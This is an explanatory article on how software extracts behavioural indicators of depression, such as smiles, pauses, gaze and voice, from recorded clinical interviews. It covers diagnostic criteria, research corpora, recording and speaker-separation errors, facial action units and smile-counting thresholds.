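# Automated behavioural indicators of depression from recorded interviews: how they are extracted, reported to clinicians and validated

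## What clinicians observe in depression and what the software is asked to do

Automated behavioural indicators of depression are numbers that software computes from a recorded conversation. They include how often a patient smiles, how far the head moves and how long the patient is silent before answering. The software measures the face, gaze, movement and voice many times a second in the video and sound of a clinical interview, then condenses the results into a short statement for a clinician. Psychiatrists have always watched and listened for these signs themselves. In their survey *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning*, Song, Huo and colleagues (2025) date the wide use of machine learning for assessing depression to 2012. The work draws on psychiatry, computer vision and speech processing.

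### Depression as a diagnosis

About 332 million people worldwide have depression, according to *SIGMA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). No laboratory test establishes the diagnosis, so clinicians count symptoms, often against the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5). A person qualifies for major depressive disorder (MDD) after having at least five of nine symptoms every day, or almost every day, for two weeks, according to *Towards automatic text-based estimation of depression through symptom prediction*. The nine are depressed mood; loss of interest or pleasure; a change in weight or appetite; too little or too much sleep; psychomotor agitation or retardation, meaning restlessness or slowing of movement and speech; fatigue; worthlessness or excessive guilt; trouble thinking or concentrating; and recurrent thoughts of death.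 Depressed mood or loss of interest must be among the five. *DSM-5 Changes* (2016), from SAMHSA, the US agency for mental health services, adds that the symptoms must cause significant distress or impairment, that a drug or a medical illness must not explain them, and that the person must never have had a manic episode. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 similarly requires five symptoms out of ten, though *Development and innovation in the ICD-11 chapter* stresses that it leaves more room for clinical judgement and cultural difference.

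Counting symptoms in this way gives very different patients the same diagnosis. *Digital Phenotyping for Differential Diagnosis of Major Depressive Episode* (Ettore, Müller and colleagues, 2023), a review of digital tools for the clinical interview, reports that more than 1,490 combinations of symptoms qualify. One patient may sleep all day and barely move, while another sleeps little and paces. There is therefore no single pattern of depressed behaviour for software to look for.

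The criteria also differ in the evidence that counts towards them. Only psychomotor change must be visible to other people. The current text of the manual, reproduced in UpToDate's *DSM 5 TR criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024), does not accept "merely subjective feelings of restlessness or being slowed down". For depressed mood, loss of interest and poor concentration, either the patient's account or someone else's observation is enough. The guilt criterion has no such alternative, and a clinician learns of guilt because the patient talks about it. In an interview, loss of interest is closer to guilt than the wording suggests. A husband may notice that his wife has stopped gardening, but a recorded interview captures only what she says about it.

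### How clinicians record what they see

Clinicians usually record nonverbal signs in the mental status examination, the psychiatrist's counterpart to the physical examination. StatPearls' *Mental Status Examination* (2024), an entry in an online medical reference, traces the standard outline to Adolf Meyer in 1918. The clinician describes the patient under headings that include appearance, behaviour, motor activity, speech, mood, affect and thought. *Mood* is the patient's own account of how they feel, which the clinician writes down verbatim. *Affect* is the clinician's reading of the patient's expression, in words such as "flat", "blunted", "tearful" or "full". If a patient reports feeling great while crying, the clinician notes that the affect is incongruent with the mood.

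Most of what software can measure falls under motor activity, speech and affect. For speech, the clinician attends to amount, fluency, rate, rhythm, volume and tone, and may note that a depressed patient talks little, slowly and quietly. StatPearls advises judging the amount of speech against the patient's personality, since speaking little may be normal for a quiet person but a symptom in someone else. It also lists many other causes of unusual movement and speech. Parkinson's disease slows movement, antipsychotic drugs can make a patient rigid or restless, a delayed answer may point to a neurocognitive disorder or to psychosis, and halting speech may only mean that the patient is speaking a second language. The clinician usually knows which of these apply, but a program that receives only the recording lacks that information.

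Rating scales turn some of this description into numbers. The Hamilton scale, which Max Hamilton published in 1960, is the most widely used clinician-administered scale. According to the overview *Hamilton Depression* (2011), its original version has 17 items about the past week and takes 20 to 30 minutes. Hamilton designed it for hospital inpatients, which is why it emphasises physical symptoms. Several items rest wholly or partly on what the rater sees. On the form *Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HAM-D)*, the retardation item runs from 0 (absent) to 4 (complete stupor), with 1 for slight and 2 for obvious retardation "at interview", and 3 if the interview is difficult. Agitation runs from 0 to 2. The depressed-mood item mixes what the patient reports with what the rater sees, which matters for later tests of the software. According to *Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HAM-D-17)*, a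 patient who admits to sadness only on questioning scores 1, one who volunteers it scores 2, and one who conveys it through face, posture, voice or weeping scores 3. *The Motor Agitation and Retardation Scale*, a finer instrument built by specialists, covers motor signs alone because two earlier scales had mixed them with cognitive symptoms.

Patients rate their own symptoms on the Patient Health Questionnaire. The PHQ-8 has eight questions about how often symptoms have been present over the last two weeks. Each answer is scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 24. *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues, 2019) gives the conventional cut-points as 5 for mild depression, 10 for moderate, 15 for moderately severe and 20 for severe. The PHQ-9 adds a ninth question, on thoughts of death or self-harm, which raises the maximum total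 to 27.

The PHQ-8 differs most from the Hamilton scale in how it assesses psychomotor change. DSM-5 counts this symptom only if others can observe it, but the PHQ-8 asks patients to recall whether other people could have noticed it. Tang and colleagues report that 74.5% of the 275 people in the most widely used research corpus answered "not at all" to this question, compared with 30.5% for the question about tiredness. The PHQ-8 covers the past two weeks and the Hamilton scale the past week, while a recording covers only the minutes of a single conversation, which may have taken place on an unusually good or bad day.

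### Why automate the observation

Most papers begin by objecting that clinical assessment of depression is subjective. Song and colleagues point to clinicians' uneven expertise and to patients who exaggerate or play down their symptoms. Barron, Heisig and colleagues (2022), in *Feasibility Analysis of Phenotype Quantification from Unstructured Clinical Interactions*, add that raters disagree with one another and that rating scales are coarse. A clinician who saw a patient three months ago also has to compare the patient's face today with a memory or a one-word note. Researchers have long known how to be more exact. In a 1964 study, researchers filmed patients admitted for depression and coded their facial movements by hand, but hand coding is slow and expensive and never became part of ordinary care.

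The other common argument for the software is that it could save time. A 20-minute scale at every follow-up visit is a burden on a clinic, and Tang and colleagues argue that estimates from the interview could relieve part of it. To avoid adding any procedure, Barron and colleagues recorded 48 open-ended conversations with eight acutely ill inpatients on consumer equipment and used software to take the measurements.

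Another reason to measure behaviour is that patients leave some symptoms unsaid. Tang and colleagues found that their model, which drew nearly all its information from the transcript, was helped least by tiredness and psychomotor change in estimating severity. They concluded that detecting the bodily symptoms would require either asking about them directly or observing the patient. This is a better argument for measuring behaviour than a general appeal to objectivity, because it concerns specific symptoms that are hard to detect from words.

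During remote visits, software could catch some signs that a busy clinician overlooks, but it could also miss others. *Reading Body Language in MDD* (Harding, 2026) relays an account from Erin Crown, a physician assistant in psychiatry. A young woman whom Crown had treated for years came in calm, made good eye contact and said that everything was fine. Crown noticed that she was twiddling her thumbs and bouncing her foot. The patient also mentioned reconciling with a brother of whom Crown had never heard, though Crown asks every new patient about siblings. Crown told her that her words and body language did not match, and the patient admitted that she had planned to attempt suicide that day. Crown concluded that she should see most patients in person because a screen can hide such a mismatch. A camera framing the patient's head and shoulders would have missed her foot, an eye-contact indicator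 would have been normal, and video alone could not have shown that Crown had never heard of the brother.

### Why depression changes nonverbal behaviour

Researchers explain the behavioural changes seen in depression in at least three ways, and the choice of explanation affects what a clinician may infer from, for example, a low number of smiles.

One explanation is social withdrawal, in which the depressed person gives fewer signals that draw others closer and more that keep them away. The main evidence comes from studies by Jeffrey Girard and colleagues that used the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers each visible facial movement as an *action unit*. Ettore and colleagues summarise one of these studies, in which 33 patients were filmed answering questions about depressed mood, guilt and suicidal thoughts. The more severe the symptoms, the less the patients moved their heads and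 the less they used action unit 12, which pulls the lip corners up, and action unit 15, which pulls them down. They used action unit 14, which tightens the lip corners and which observers associate with contempt, more often. The decrease in action unit 15 is important evidence for this explanation, because if severe depression simply made people look sadder, they should turn their mouths down more often. On the withdrawal account, they do it less because a sad face invites comfort. A larger comparison in the same review, of 100 patients with 83 healthy people, fits this explanation less well. The patients smiled less, made less eye contact and held their heads down more, but none of these behaviours varied with the severity of the depression or changed significantly after treatment. That looks more like a stable difference between the groups than a state that comes and goes with the illness.

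Blunted reactivity is a different idea, that depressed people respond less to both pleasant and unpleasant events. It predicts fewer smiles and fewer frowns. Song and colleagues find broad agreement in the literature that positive expressions decline, but studies contradict each other on whether negative ones increase or decrease. The 100 patients just mentioned frowned and cried more than the healthy group, which counts against a general blunting. An interview is a poor test of the idea because a patient who has just been asked about guilt and suicide has little to smile at, so the absence of smiles may reflect the questions. Separating the two explanations takes both pleasant and unpleasant material. One study in Ettore and colleagues' review used film clips, questions, texts and pictures of positive, neutral and negative tone with 104 depressed and 104 healthy people. Its classifiers told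 the groups apart better on positive material than on negative.

The third explanation, motor slowing, does not involve emotion. *Psychomotor semiology in depression* describes a retardation that affects all bodily movement, including gait, facial expression and speech. Much of the evidence comes from the voice. In a study of 105 patients cited by Ettore and colleagues, more severe depression went with longer total pauses and slower speech. In *Unveiling the Landscape of Clinical Depression Assessment*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2025) recorded depressed patients and healthy controls at a Chinese hospital on the same short speaking tasks. The patients averaged 392 words in 172 seconds and the controls 519 words in 125 seconds, so the patients spoke at a little over half the controls' pace. However, slow speech could equally come from slow thinking, and Song and colleagues trace some vocal changes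 to impaired working memory. General slowing also does not explain why action unit 14 should increase. In addition, some patients are agitated. Among Barron and colleagues' eight patients, the only one with anxious depression moved her head less as she recovered, whereas a rule based on slowing would predict more movement.

Patients may smile less because they are avoiding contact, feel little emotion or move their faces slowly, and a smile count alone cannot distinguish these causes. Only motor slowing corresponds to a diagnostic criterion that the clinician has to observe. Other indicators distinguish them better; for instance, slow head movement during neutral small talk fits motor slowing more readily than blunted emotion.

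### From a lip movement to a sentence

Because a behaviour does not always have its usual meaning, the example below separates the steps from video recording to clinical claim, using smiling and invented numbers.

A *measurement* is a number that software takes directly from the signal. For each frame of video, a program estimates how strongly the lip corners are pulled up (action unit 12), perhaps 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 5. At 30 frames a second, a sixteen-minute interview yields 28,800 such numbers for this one movement.

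A *behavioural indicator* is a named behaviour that software computes from many measurements. To get *smiles per minute*, someone has to decide how strong a movement must be and how long it must last to count as a smile, and whether to include smiles made while the interviewer is talking. If the program finds 12 smiles in the sixteen minutes, the indicator is 0.75 smiles per minute. Different decisions would have given a different figure from the same recording.

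The clinician reads a *summary*, such as "The patient smiled about once every 80 seconds, less often than most people in the reference group." The *reference group* is the set of people the patient is compared with, and the comparison means little unless the clinician knows who they were. This summary describes only behaviour. Adding "reduced positive affect, consistent with depression" would introduce an *interpretation*, a claim about the patient's condition that the smile count does not establish.

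Real systems often mix indicators with clinical interpretations of them. *From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment* (2026) shows a sample report from a system called BehavDep, which gives a patient a 60.5% probability of a depressive state. The report lists speech latency (the delay before answering), long pauses and reduced fluency as evidence. It describes these as patterns of reduced speech energy and psychomotor slowing. Latency and pauses are indicators, but psychomotor slowing is a clinical interpretation of them, and the rival explanations in the last section suggest that others are possible. Two mental health professionals who reviewed the evidence found it well aligned with the patient's observed behaviour, which supports the indicators more directly than it supports the interpretation.

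Fu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *EDA*, separate the steps more fully. Their annotators mark where a behaviour occurs in a recording without using the depression label, and only afterwards does the system compare the marks with those of labelled people. This separation was useful when they tested two collections of video blogs, D-Vlog and LMVD, because a downward head posture was weakly associated with depression in D-Vlog but not in LMVD. The posture appeared in 92.9% of D-Vlog recordings with a depression label and 82.0% of those without, compared with 21.8% and 22.0% in LMVD.

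The last term is the *reference standard*, the assessment against which researchers test an indicator. For the smiling patient, it might be a PHQ-8 score of 14. Researchers would then check whether, across many patients, fewer smiles per minute go with higher scores. This test still relies on the subjectivity that automation was supposed to remove, because the score comes from the patient's own recollection of two weeks. The PHQ-8 also has no questions about smiling. The Hamilton scale has a different problem. Its rater may have given the patient a 3 for depressed mood because of a sad face, and if so, the score and a facial indicator agree partly because both are based on the patient's face.

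### The recordings behind most of the research

Clinical interviews are private and few research groups can share them, so much of the published work uses one family of recordings. *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) introduced the parent collection, which grew out of SimSensei, a project to build a computer that interviews people and detects signs of distress. Participants talk to Ellie, an animated woman on a screen. In the part called DAIC-WOZ (for "Wizard of Oz"), a person in another room controlled Ellie. The *DAIC-WOZ Database* page of USC ICT, the University of Southern California institute that distributes the data, lists 189 sessions of 7 to 33 minutes, averaging 16. Recipients get the participant's audio, a transcript and data on facial features. The terms of participants' consent allow only academics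 and other non-profit researchers to apply for access.

The extended version, E-DAIC, adds interviews that Ellie conducted without human control. It holds 275 interviews with US adults from the general and veteran populations, about 73 hours in total. Ringeval and colleagues prepared it for a 2019 competition and set the split that nearly everyone has used since: 163 interviews for training a model, 56 for adjusting it (the "development" set) and 56 for the final test. They put only autonomous interviews in the test set, so models are tested on a change of interviewer as well as on new people. Each participant's label is a PHQ-8 score, and researchers usually count a score of 10 or more as depressed. Using that cutoff, *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) reports about 3.2 non-depressed participants for every depressed one, with few severe cases. This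 imbalance is one of several weaknesses of the corpus as a test.

D-Vlog, a video-blog collection in Fu and colleagues' comparison, differs from the interview sets because its speakers were not given prepared questions or tasks. LMVD also consists of video blogs. It has no fixed test division, so Fu and colleagues split it into ten parts and tested on each in turn. C-MIND, the hospital set from which Chen and colleagues' speaking rates come, includes 86 patients with major depressive disorder and 83 healthy controls. Participants answered short interview prompts, described pictures and listed words by category. Two senior psychiatrists made each diagnosis face to face under DSM-5.

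## Recording the interview and separating the patient's signals

The corpora described so far had fixed recording conditions. A clinic that wants indicators from its own interviews has to choose a camera, a microphone and a room, and each choice degrades some indicators more than others.

### Camera, light and connection

Studies have used quite different recording set-ups. Barron and colleagues used a $350 video recorder and a $699 wireless clip-on microphone. In *Acoustic and Facial Features From Clinical Interviews for Machine Learning–Based Psychiatric Diagnosis*, the patient and interviewer both wore headset microphones, and an iPad was pointed at the patient's face. In *A novel approach to depression detection using POV glasses and machine learning*, Kayış, Çelik and colleagues (2025) had the clinician wear glasses with a built-in camera and microphone, about 100 cm from the patient,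 in a room lit at 400–600 lux (about the level of a bright office). In *Multimodal mental health assessment with remote interviews*, Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues recorded Zoom calls that patients joined on their own laptops, tablets or phones.

Camera position matters most for gaze. If the clinician wears camera glasses, a patient who makes eye contact is looking almost straight into the lens. On a video call, the lens is usually above the clinician's face on the screen, so a patient making eye contact appears to look slightly down. The drawback of glasses is that the camera turns with the clinician's head, so a nod by the clinician can register as head movement by the patient, and a glance at the notes takes the patient out of the picture. Such glances could be frequent, since in three conversations recorded for *MAGiC*, a system for analysing gaze between two people, gaze data were missing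 for 47% to 59% of the interviewer's frames, mainly because the interviewer was looking down to read the questions.

Frame rate limits which fast movements the software can count. A blink lasts a few tenths of a second at most, so it spans several frames at the 30 frames a second that Kayış and colleagues recorded, but it can easily fall between the frames that Jiang and colleagues analysed, which were a second apart. Slower expressions can be measured at a lower rate, and *Markers of positive affect and brain state synchrony*, a study of melancholic depression, treats 10 frames a second as enough for smiles that build up during a comedy clip. Some definitions also depend on the frame rate, even when this isn't stated. Kayış and colleagues count a head movement as rapid if the angle changes by more than 5 degrees from one frame to the next. At 30 frames a second that means turning faster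 than 150 degrees a second, but at 15 frames a second the threshold drops to 75. The same patient would seem to make more rapid movements at the lower frame rate, and many webcams record fewer frames a second in a dim room.

The main problem with poor light is that the software may fail to find the face. *Audience facial expressions detected by automated face analysis software* describes a concert where researchers filmed the audience. Ceiling lights cast shadows below people's faces, and the program failed on some of the faces. *Quantifying the efficacy of an automated facial coding software* analysed head-camera footage in which blur, bad light and partly hidden faces were common. FaceReader, a commercial program that scores facial expressions, found a usable face in only about 25% of that footage.

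Compression is harder to notice because the software still finds a face and labels its expression. Morjan and Cojocar (2025), in *Automatic Emotion Recognition from Videos*, saved a video of one person speaking for 9 minutes and 24 seconds at progressively lower quality and ran two expression-recognition models on each version. They treated each model's labels on the best version as correct. Mild compression changed little. At low resolution with heavy compression, one model kept its original label on only about 85% of frames and the other on a little over 90%. One frame's label changed from "neutral" to "disgust". Both models still gave wrong labels high confidence scores, so a clinic cannot use those scores to catch a bad video. The percentages are only a rough guide because the test used one person's face.

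In open air, doubling the distance between the mouth and the microphone lowers the sound level by about six decibels, so a patient who slumps back from a desk microphone seems to speak more quietly. In *Comparing acoustic analyses of speech data collected remotely*, Zhang, Jepson and colleagues (2021) recorded seven people holding vowels on three devices at once: a good recorder with its microphone about 15 cm away, a phone at 10–20 cm and a laptop running Zoom at 40–50 cm. Average pitch was practically the same on all three, but the formants, the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another, differed. With one analysis program, the second formant measured from the Zoom recordings was 196 Hz too low on average, which would distort any indicator of how clearly a patient separates vowels. The loudness of the Zoom recordings also dropped sharply at random moments. The study used a 2020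 version of Zoom with default noise suppression, and Zoom has since added a setting that preserves the original sound, so these dropouts may be rarer now.

Phone lines similarly distort recordings. In *Acoustic Changes in Voicemail Transmission Induced by Mobile Phones*, patients' average pitch was almost the same recorded directly (126.7 Hz) and as voicemail (126.5 Hz). But voicemail raised their average shimmer, the variation in loudness from one vocal-fold cycle to the next, from 2.6% to 6.2%, above the reference limit of 3%.

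### Separating the two voices

Many recordings capture both voices on one microphone, so software has to work out who speaks when, a task called speaker diarization. *Powerset multi-class cross entropy loss for neural speaker diarization* (2023) describes how pyannote, a widely used open-source toolkit, does this. A neural network processes the recording in five-second windows, each starting half a second after the last, and marks when each voice in the window is active. For each voice in a window, the software then computes an *embedding*, a list of numbers that characterises how the voice sounds, using only moments when that person speaks alone. It groups similar embeddings from the whole recording and treats each group as one speaker. The output labels speakers only by number, for example speaker 1 from 0:04 to 0:09 and speaker 2 from 0:10 to 0:31.

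The software also needs a rule for deciding which speaker is the patient. Tang and colleagues chose whoever talked longest and did not check the choices by hand. *ADAPTS* (2026), which describes a system for tracking symptoms from interviews, identifies the clinician as the speaker who opens with questions like those in a Hamilton interview, but this does not help when a conversation has no such questions. The longest-speaker rule is most likely to fail for severely slowed patients who answer in single words, because they may talk less than the interviewer. The software would then measure the interviewer's voice and report it as the patient's.

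The interviewer's voice has to be removed because an average pitch or speech rate over two people describes neither of them. The interviewer's words can also reveal whether the patient is depressed. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, trained models to detect depression from the interviewer's turns alone. In ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 64 depressed people and 52 controls, one model had an F1 score of 0.98 on the interviewer's words and 0.79 on the patient's. (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1.) In the two DAIC collections, the models relied on a few of Ellie's prompts, such as whether the participant still goes to therapy, because the next questions depend on the reply. The interviewer's words had a less consistent advantage on held-out test interviews. On those from DAIC-WOZ, the same type of model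 scored 0.68 on the participant's words and 0.53 on the interviewer's. Even so, Tang and colleagues' severity estimates were less accurate when they left the interviewer's speech in.

Separating the signals should remove only the interviewer's sound and words. It must keep the times of the interviewer's turns, because the software cannot compute speech latency without them.

Researchers score diarization by its *error rate*, which is the total duration of missed speech, non-speech marked as speech and speech given to the wrong person, divided by the total speaking time. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems on 196.6 hours of phone calls, meetings and online video, and the best had an error rate of 11.2%. Clinical conversations are harder. *From Who Said What to Who They Are* (2025) reports error rates of 21% and 23% for two open-source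 tools on real clinician–patient recordings. *DiaWhisper-DPO* (Li, Barata and colleagues, 2026) reports 57% for the best of three standard pipelines on Chinese depression interviews, though the publishers had altered the voices for privacy, which may have made them harder to tell apart. The paper's own model, which transcribes and assigns roles in one pass, lowered this to 31% but still gave about a quarter of the turns to the wrong person.

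Colonel, Katzman and colleagues (2026), in *Role-guided Speaker Deletion Verification in Clinical Psychiatry Speech Recordings*, explain why the speakers in psychiatric sessions are hard to separate. Clinicians murmur "mmhmm" while the patient is talking, the two may begin to match each other's intonation, and the patient's voice changes with emotion during the session. They ran a standard pipeline on 48 sessions averaging 42 minutes and had people listen for mistakes. After the software deleted the clinician, a median of 7.5 seconds of clinician speech remained, not counting murmurs. When it deleted the patient instead, a median of 23 seconds of patient speech remained, presumably mostly because the software had attributed that speech to the clinician.

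A few seconds of error in a 42-minute recording will hardly change average pitch, but timing indicators are more sensitive. Lanzendörfer and colleagues found that missed speech was the most common error, that most of it was at the edges of turns, and that the missed pieces averaged about 350 milliseconds. If the software misses that much at the start of an answer, a one-second delay is measured as 1.35 seconds and the patient appears slower to respond than they were. Transcription software can also insert words that nobody said during long silences, so *ADAPTS* first runs a detector that finds the stretches containing speech.

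A clinic can avoid much of this by recording each person separately. Zoom can save one audio file per speaker, and *Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia (AMP® SCZ)*, a large study of people at high risk of psychosis, uses this setting.

### Following the face and aligning the streams

In each frame of video, the software finds a face, places landmarks on the eyes, mouth and other features, then rotates and scales the face to a standard size. OpenFace, the free program that produced the facial data in E-DAIC, uses an image of 112 by 112 pixels. The software must also match each person's face from one frame to the next. According to *Measuring engagement among older adults using a multidimensional approach to communication*, OpenFace can detect several faces at once but cannot track each person over time, so the researchers first cropped the video to one face. Without cropping,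 the software could count the clinician's smiles as the patient's when a recorded call shows both people side by side.

The software then has to align the sound and picture in time. Tang and colleagues did this by averaging the facial and vocal measurements over each utterance in the transcript. In 83 of the 275 E-DAIC transcripts, the last line carried the session's first start time, so that utterance appeared to last the whole interview until they corrected it. Networks can also introduce timing errors. Some participants in the live online interviews of *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* complained that sound and picture had drifted apart. A half-second drift barely affects smiles per minute, but it can distort an indicator that combines the two streams, such as smiling while speaking. Automatic tools can correct a constant offset.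 In its developers' tests, *FaceSync* aligned recordings about as accurately as people did by hand.

### Which recordings to keep

Some checks can run as soon as a file arrives. The system in *Enabling FAIR data stewardship in complex international multi-site studies* checks each interview's length, whether its sound level lies between 40 and 90 decibels, how many faces appear and how often two appear together. It alerts the research team to anything unusual.

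Researchers then need a rule for excluding bad recordings. Bertrand, Pokorny and colleagues (2026), in *Computerized assessments of emotional expression and emotional reactivity predict negative symptoms*, ran FaceReader on Zoom interviews with people at high risk of psychosis and with healthy controls. They checked every video for problems with light, movement and visibility, and excluded any in which more than 20% of the frames could not be analysed. Quality control removed 14 participants and left 142. They analysed ten minutes per person at 25 frames a second, so an included video could be missing up to two minutes of data. Kayış and colleagues also set a 20% limit per person, but they dropped any segment with 10% or more missing and interpolated gaps of one or two frames. *Quantifying dynamic facial expressions under naturalistic conditions* allows only 0.5%, or three seconds in ten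 minutes.

A stricter rule gives cleaner data but is likely to exclude more of the depressed patients who slouch or hold their heads down. At the concert, the number of unusable faces grew during the evening as listeners slouched or rested their heads in their hands. Depressed patients may do the same in an interview, and the study of 100 patients described earlier found that they held their heads down more than healthy people.

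### A zero is not a gap

A FaceReader happiness score of 0 means the software found the face in that frame and detected no happy expression. If it cannot find the face, it gives no score. Bertrand and colleagues kept the zeros and excluded the frames without a score. Software that stores both as 0 records frames in which no face was found as frames without a happy expression.

Suppose that the invented patient from the earlier example, with 28,800 frames in sixteen minutes, has an average lip-corner movement of 0.50 whenever the face is visible, and that the software loses the face in 20% of frames because the patient is looking at the floor. Averaging only the 23,040 tracked frames gives 0.50, but counting the other 5,760 as zeros lowers the average to 0.40. In general, if a share *m* of the frames is lost and counted as zeros, the average shrinks to (1 − *m*) times its proper value. This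 error always makes the patient look less expressive, which is also the expected effect of depression. Including the lost time also lowers the rate of smiling. Twelve smiles in sixteen minutes is 0.75 a minute, but over the 12.8 minutes when the face was visible it is 0.94.

Leaving out the lost frames is better, though it assumes that the face behaved much the same while hidden, which is doubtful for a patient who covers her face to cry. It can also make a patient's behaviour look healthier than it was. Kayış and colleagues discarded frames in which the gaze pointed more than about 20 degrees up or down. If eye contact is then measured as a share of the remaining frames, someone who stares at the floor for half the interview and at the clinician for the other half scores 100%. For their classifier, they also filled in some missing values with the median of the other participants, which makes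 a patient look typical where data are missing. Clinicians therefore need to see the share of usable frames beside the indicator.

### How the interview shapes the behaviour

Even a flawless recording captures only how the patient behaved in one conversation. Kayış and colleagues asked patients how they had been feeling, what a typical day was like, and about one good and one bad moment. They took 30 seconds from each answer and averaged the four. Leaving out the good moment would probably have lowered the smiling score. In *Acoustic and Facial Features From Clinical Interviews*, the interviewers asked neutral questions about a typical dinner, a television show or a pet. Fixed questions make patients easier to compare, because in an open conversation a smile count partly reflects what the two people talked about. A script does not fully remove this problem, since Ellie's follow-up questions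 vary with the patient's answers.

Short recordings can also make smile rates unstable. The four segments add up to two minutes, in which a patient who smiles 0.75 times a minute would smile once or twice, and one extra smile could double the rate. Bertrand and colleagues used the first ten minutes of each interview, which covered background questions. Scores from different segments agreed almost perfectly (a reliability of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect), so people who were expressive in one part tended to be expressive in another. This agreement within a single sitting doesn't show whether the same person would score similarly on another day. Ten minutes of background questions may also miss how a patient's face changes when the conversation turns to symptoms.

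The interviewer also affects the scores. In Bertrand and colleagues' data, differences between interviewers accounted for 11% to 21% of the variation in four of the nine FaceReader scores, including happiness, but almost none in disgust. The virtual interviewer Ellie reduces this variation because it chooses from 191 set prompts and cannot start to match a patient's intonation, as a human clinician may. But indicators collected with Ellie come from a conversation unlike the one a clinic will record.

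Suppose a patient talks to a nurse in person in March about a new grandchild, then in June talks to a different clinician about a debt, on a phone in a dim kitchen. The June recording could show fewer smiles and a quieter, rougher voice even if her depression had not changed. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers not to compare recordings from different devices. For follow-up visits, the clinic should also keep the interviewer, the questions and the interview length the same, or at least record what changed.

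## Measuring facial expression

After the software finds the patient's face and scales it to a standard size, it measures the face's movements. Most systems take their categories of movement from the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978 for people who code film and video by eye.

### Action units

A trained coder records which action units appear, when each starts and stops, and how strong it is on a five-point scale from a trace to the maximum. Six action units come up repeatedly in research on depression.

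| Action unit | Name | What an observer sees | Emotions often read into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Brow lowerer | Brows move down and together, often with vertical lines between them | Sadness, anger, anxiety, fear, confusion |
| 6 | Cheek raiser | Cheeks lift and the skin beside the eyes crinkles | Happiness, together with 12 |
| 12 | Lip corner puller | Lip corners move up and back | Happiness |
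| 14 | Dimpler | Lip corners tighten and press inwards | Contempt |
| 15 | Lip corner depressor | Lip corners turn down | Sadness |
| 17 | Chin raiser | The chin pushes the lower lip up | Disgust, anger |

The last column is not part of the coding, since a coder records that the lip corners went up but not why. Guan and Yin (2026), in *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions*, stress that an action unit describes a facial movement and is not a psychiatric category.

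Action units often occur together, so a researcher also has to decide which combination counts as a given behaviour. In *Mood Induction in Depressive Patients*, a coder who did not know which participants were depressed marked a happy expression only when action units 6 and 12 occurred together. A polite smile that moved only the mouth would not have counted. A program that detects smiles from action unit 12 alone would include it, so the two smile counts would measure different things.

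### From a video frame to an intensity

OpenFace, an automatic detector, places landmarks on the face using small neural networks that estimate how likely each nearby spot is to be the right position. A model of face shape keeps the points plausible as a set. OpenFace then standardises the face so that a tilted or distant head does not look like a change of expression. This also removes head movement from the image, so Guan and Yin advise storing the head's position separately.

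The program next divides the standardised image into small patches and counts the brightness edges that run in each direction within each patch, a description called a *histogram of oriented gradients*. Pulling up the lip corners deepens the fold between nose and mouth, which changes the counts there. For each action unit, a linear model turns the counts into an intensity between 0 and 5:

intensity = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

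The *x* values are the edge counts. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on six collections of faces, five of spontaneous expressions and one of posed ones. Other tools replace individual steps, such as MediaPipe, which fits a mesh of 468 points to the face.

The intensity is an estimate whose quality varies by action unit. OpenFace agrees with human coders much better on action unit 12 than on 15, and it can miss faint movement. In *Quantifying dynamic facial expressions under naturalistic conditions*, action units 2 and 5, which raise the outer brow and upper eyelid, stayed at exactly zero throughout the recording for most participants, so the researchers dropped both. They also excluded five people who scored zero throughout on any other action unit, because their method could not handle constant values. Four of the five had melancholic depression. The researchers acknowledge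 that these may have been the people with the most impaired expression.

OpenFace can also adjust each person's intensities to their own usual face. This is unhelpful for comparing people, because a patient whose face hardly moves all session would score closer to everyone else. *Markers of positive affect and brain state synchrony* switched the adjustment off for this reason. But resting faces differ, so without the adjustment someone with deep lines between the brows may score on action unit 4 without moving.

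Talking moves the lips and chin, so a patient who says little in an interview may score lower on the mouth action units even if she smiles as much as anyone else. Researchers can reduce this effect by comparing only stretches in which the patient is listening, though that leaves much less video.

### From intensities to smiles

A common rule for finding smiles in the curve of intensity over time has three settings. The *onset threshold* is the intensity a frame must reach to count as smiling. The software joins two stretches of smiling if the pause between them is no longer than the *gap limit*, then discards any stretch shorter than the *minimum duration*.

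Take ten invented seconds of action unit 12. To keep the list short, each number is the average over half a second, though real software would apply the rule to every frame:

0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 1.7, 2.2, 2.3, 1.8, 1.3, 1.2, 1.4, 1.9, 2.4, 2.1, 1.6, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.0

The patient smiles, relaxes slightly around the fourth second, smiles again and stops. With a gap limit of half a second and a minimum duration of one second, the result depends on the threshold.

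| Onset threshold | Time at or above it | Smiles | Smiles per minute | Share of time smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5–7.0 s | 1 | 6 | 55% |
| 1.5 | 1.5–3.5 s and 5.0–7.0 s | 2 | 12 | 40% |
| 2.5 | none | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.5 doubles the smile rate but lowers the share of time spent smiling. The gap limit and minimum duration also affect the results. At a threshold of 1.5, a gap limit of two seconds would join the two smiles into one lasting 5.5 seconds. At a threshold of 2.0, each peak lasts exactly one second, which is just long enough to count, but a minimum duration of 1.5 seconds would remove both.

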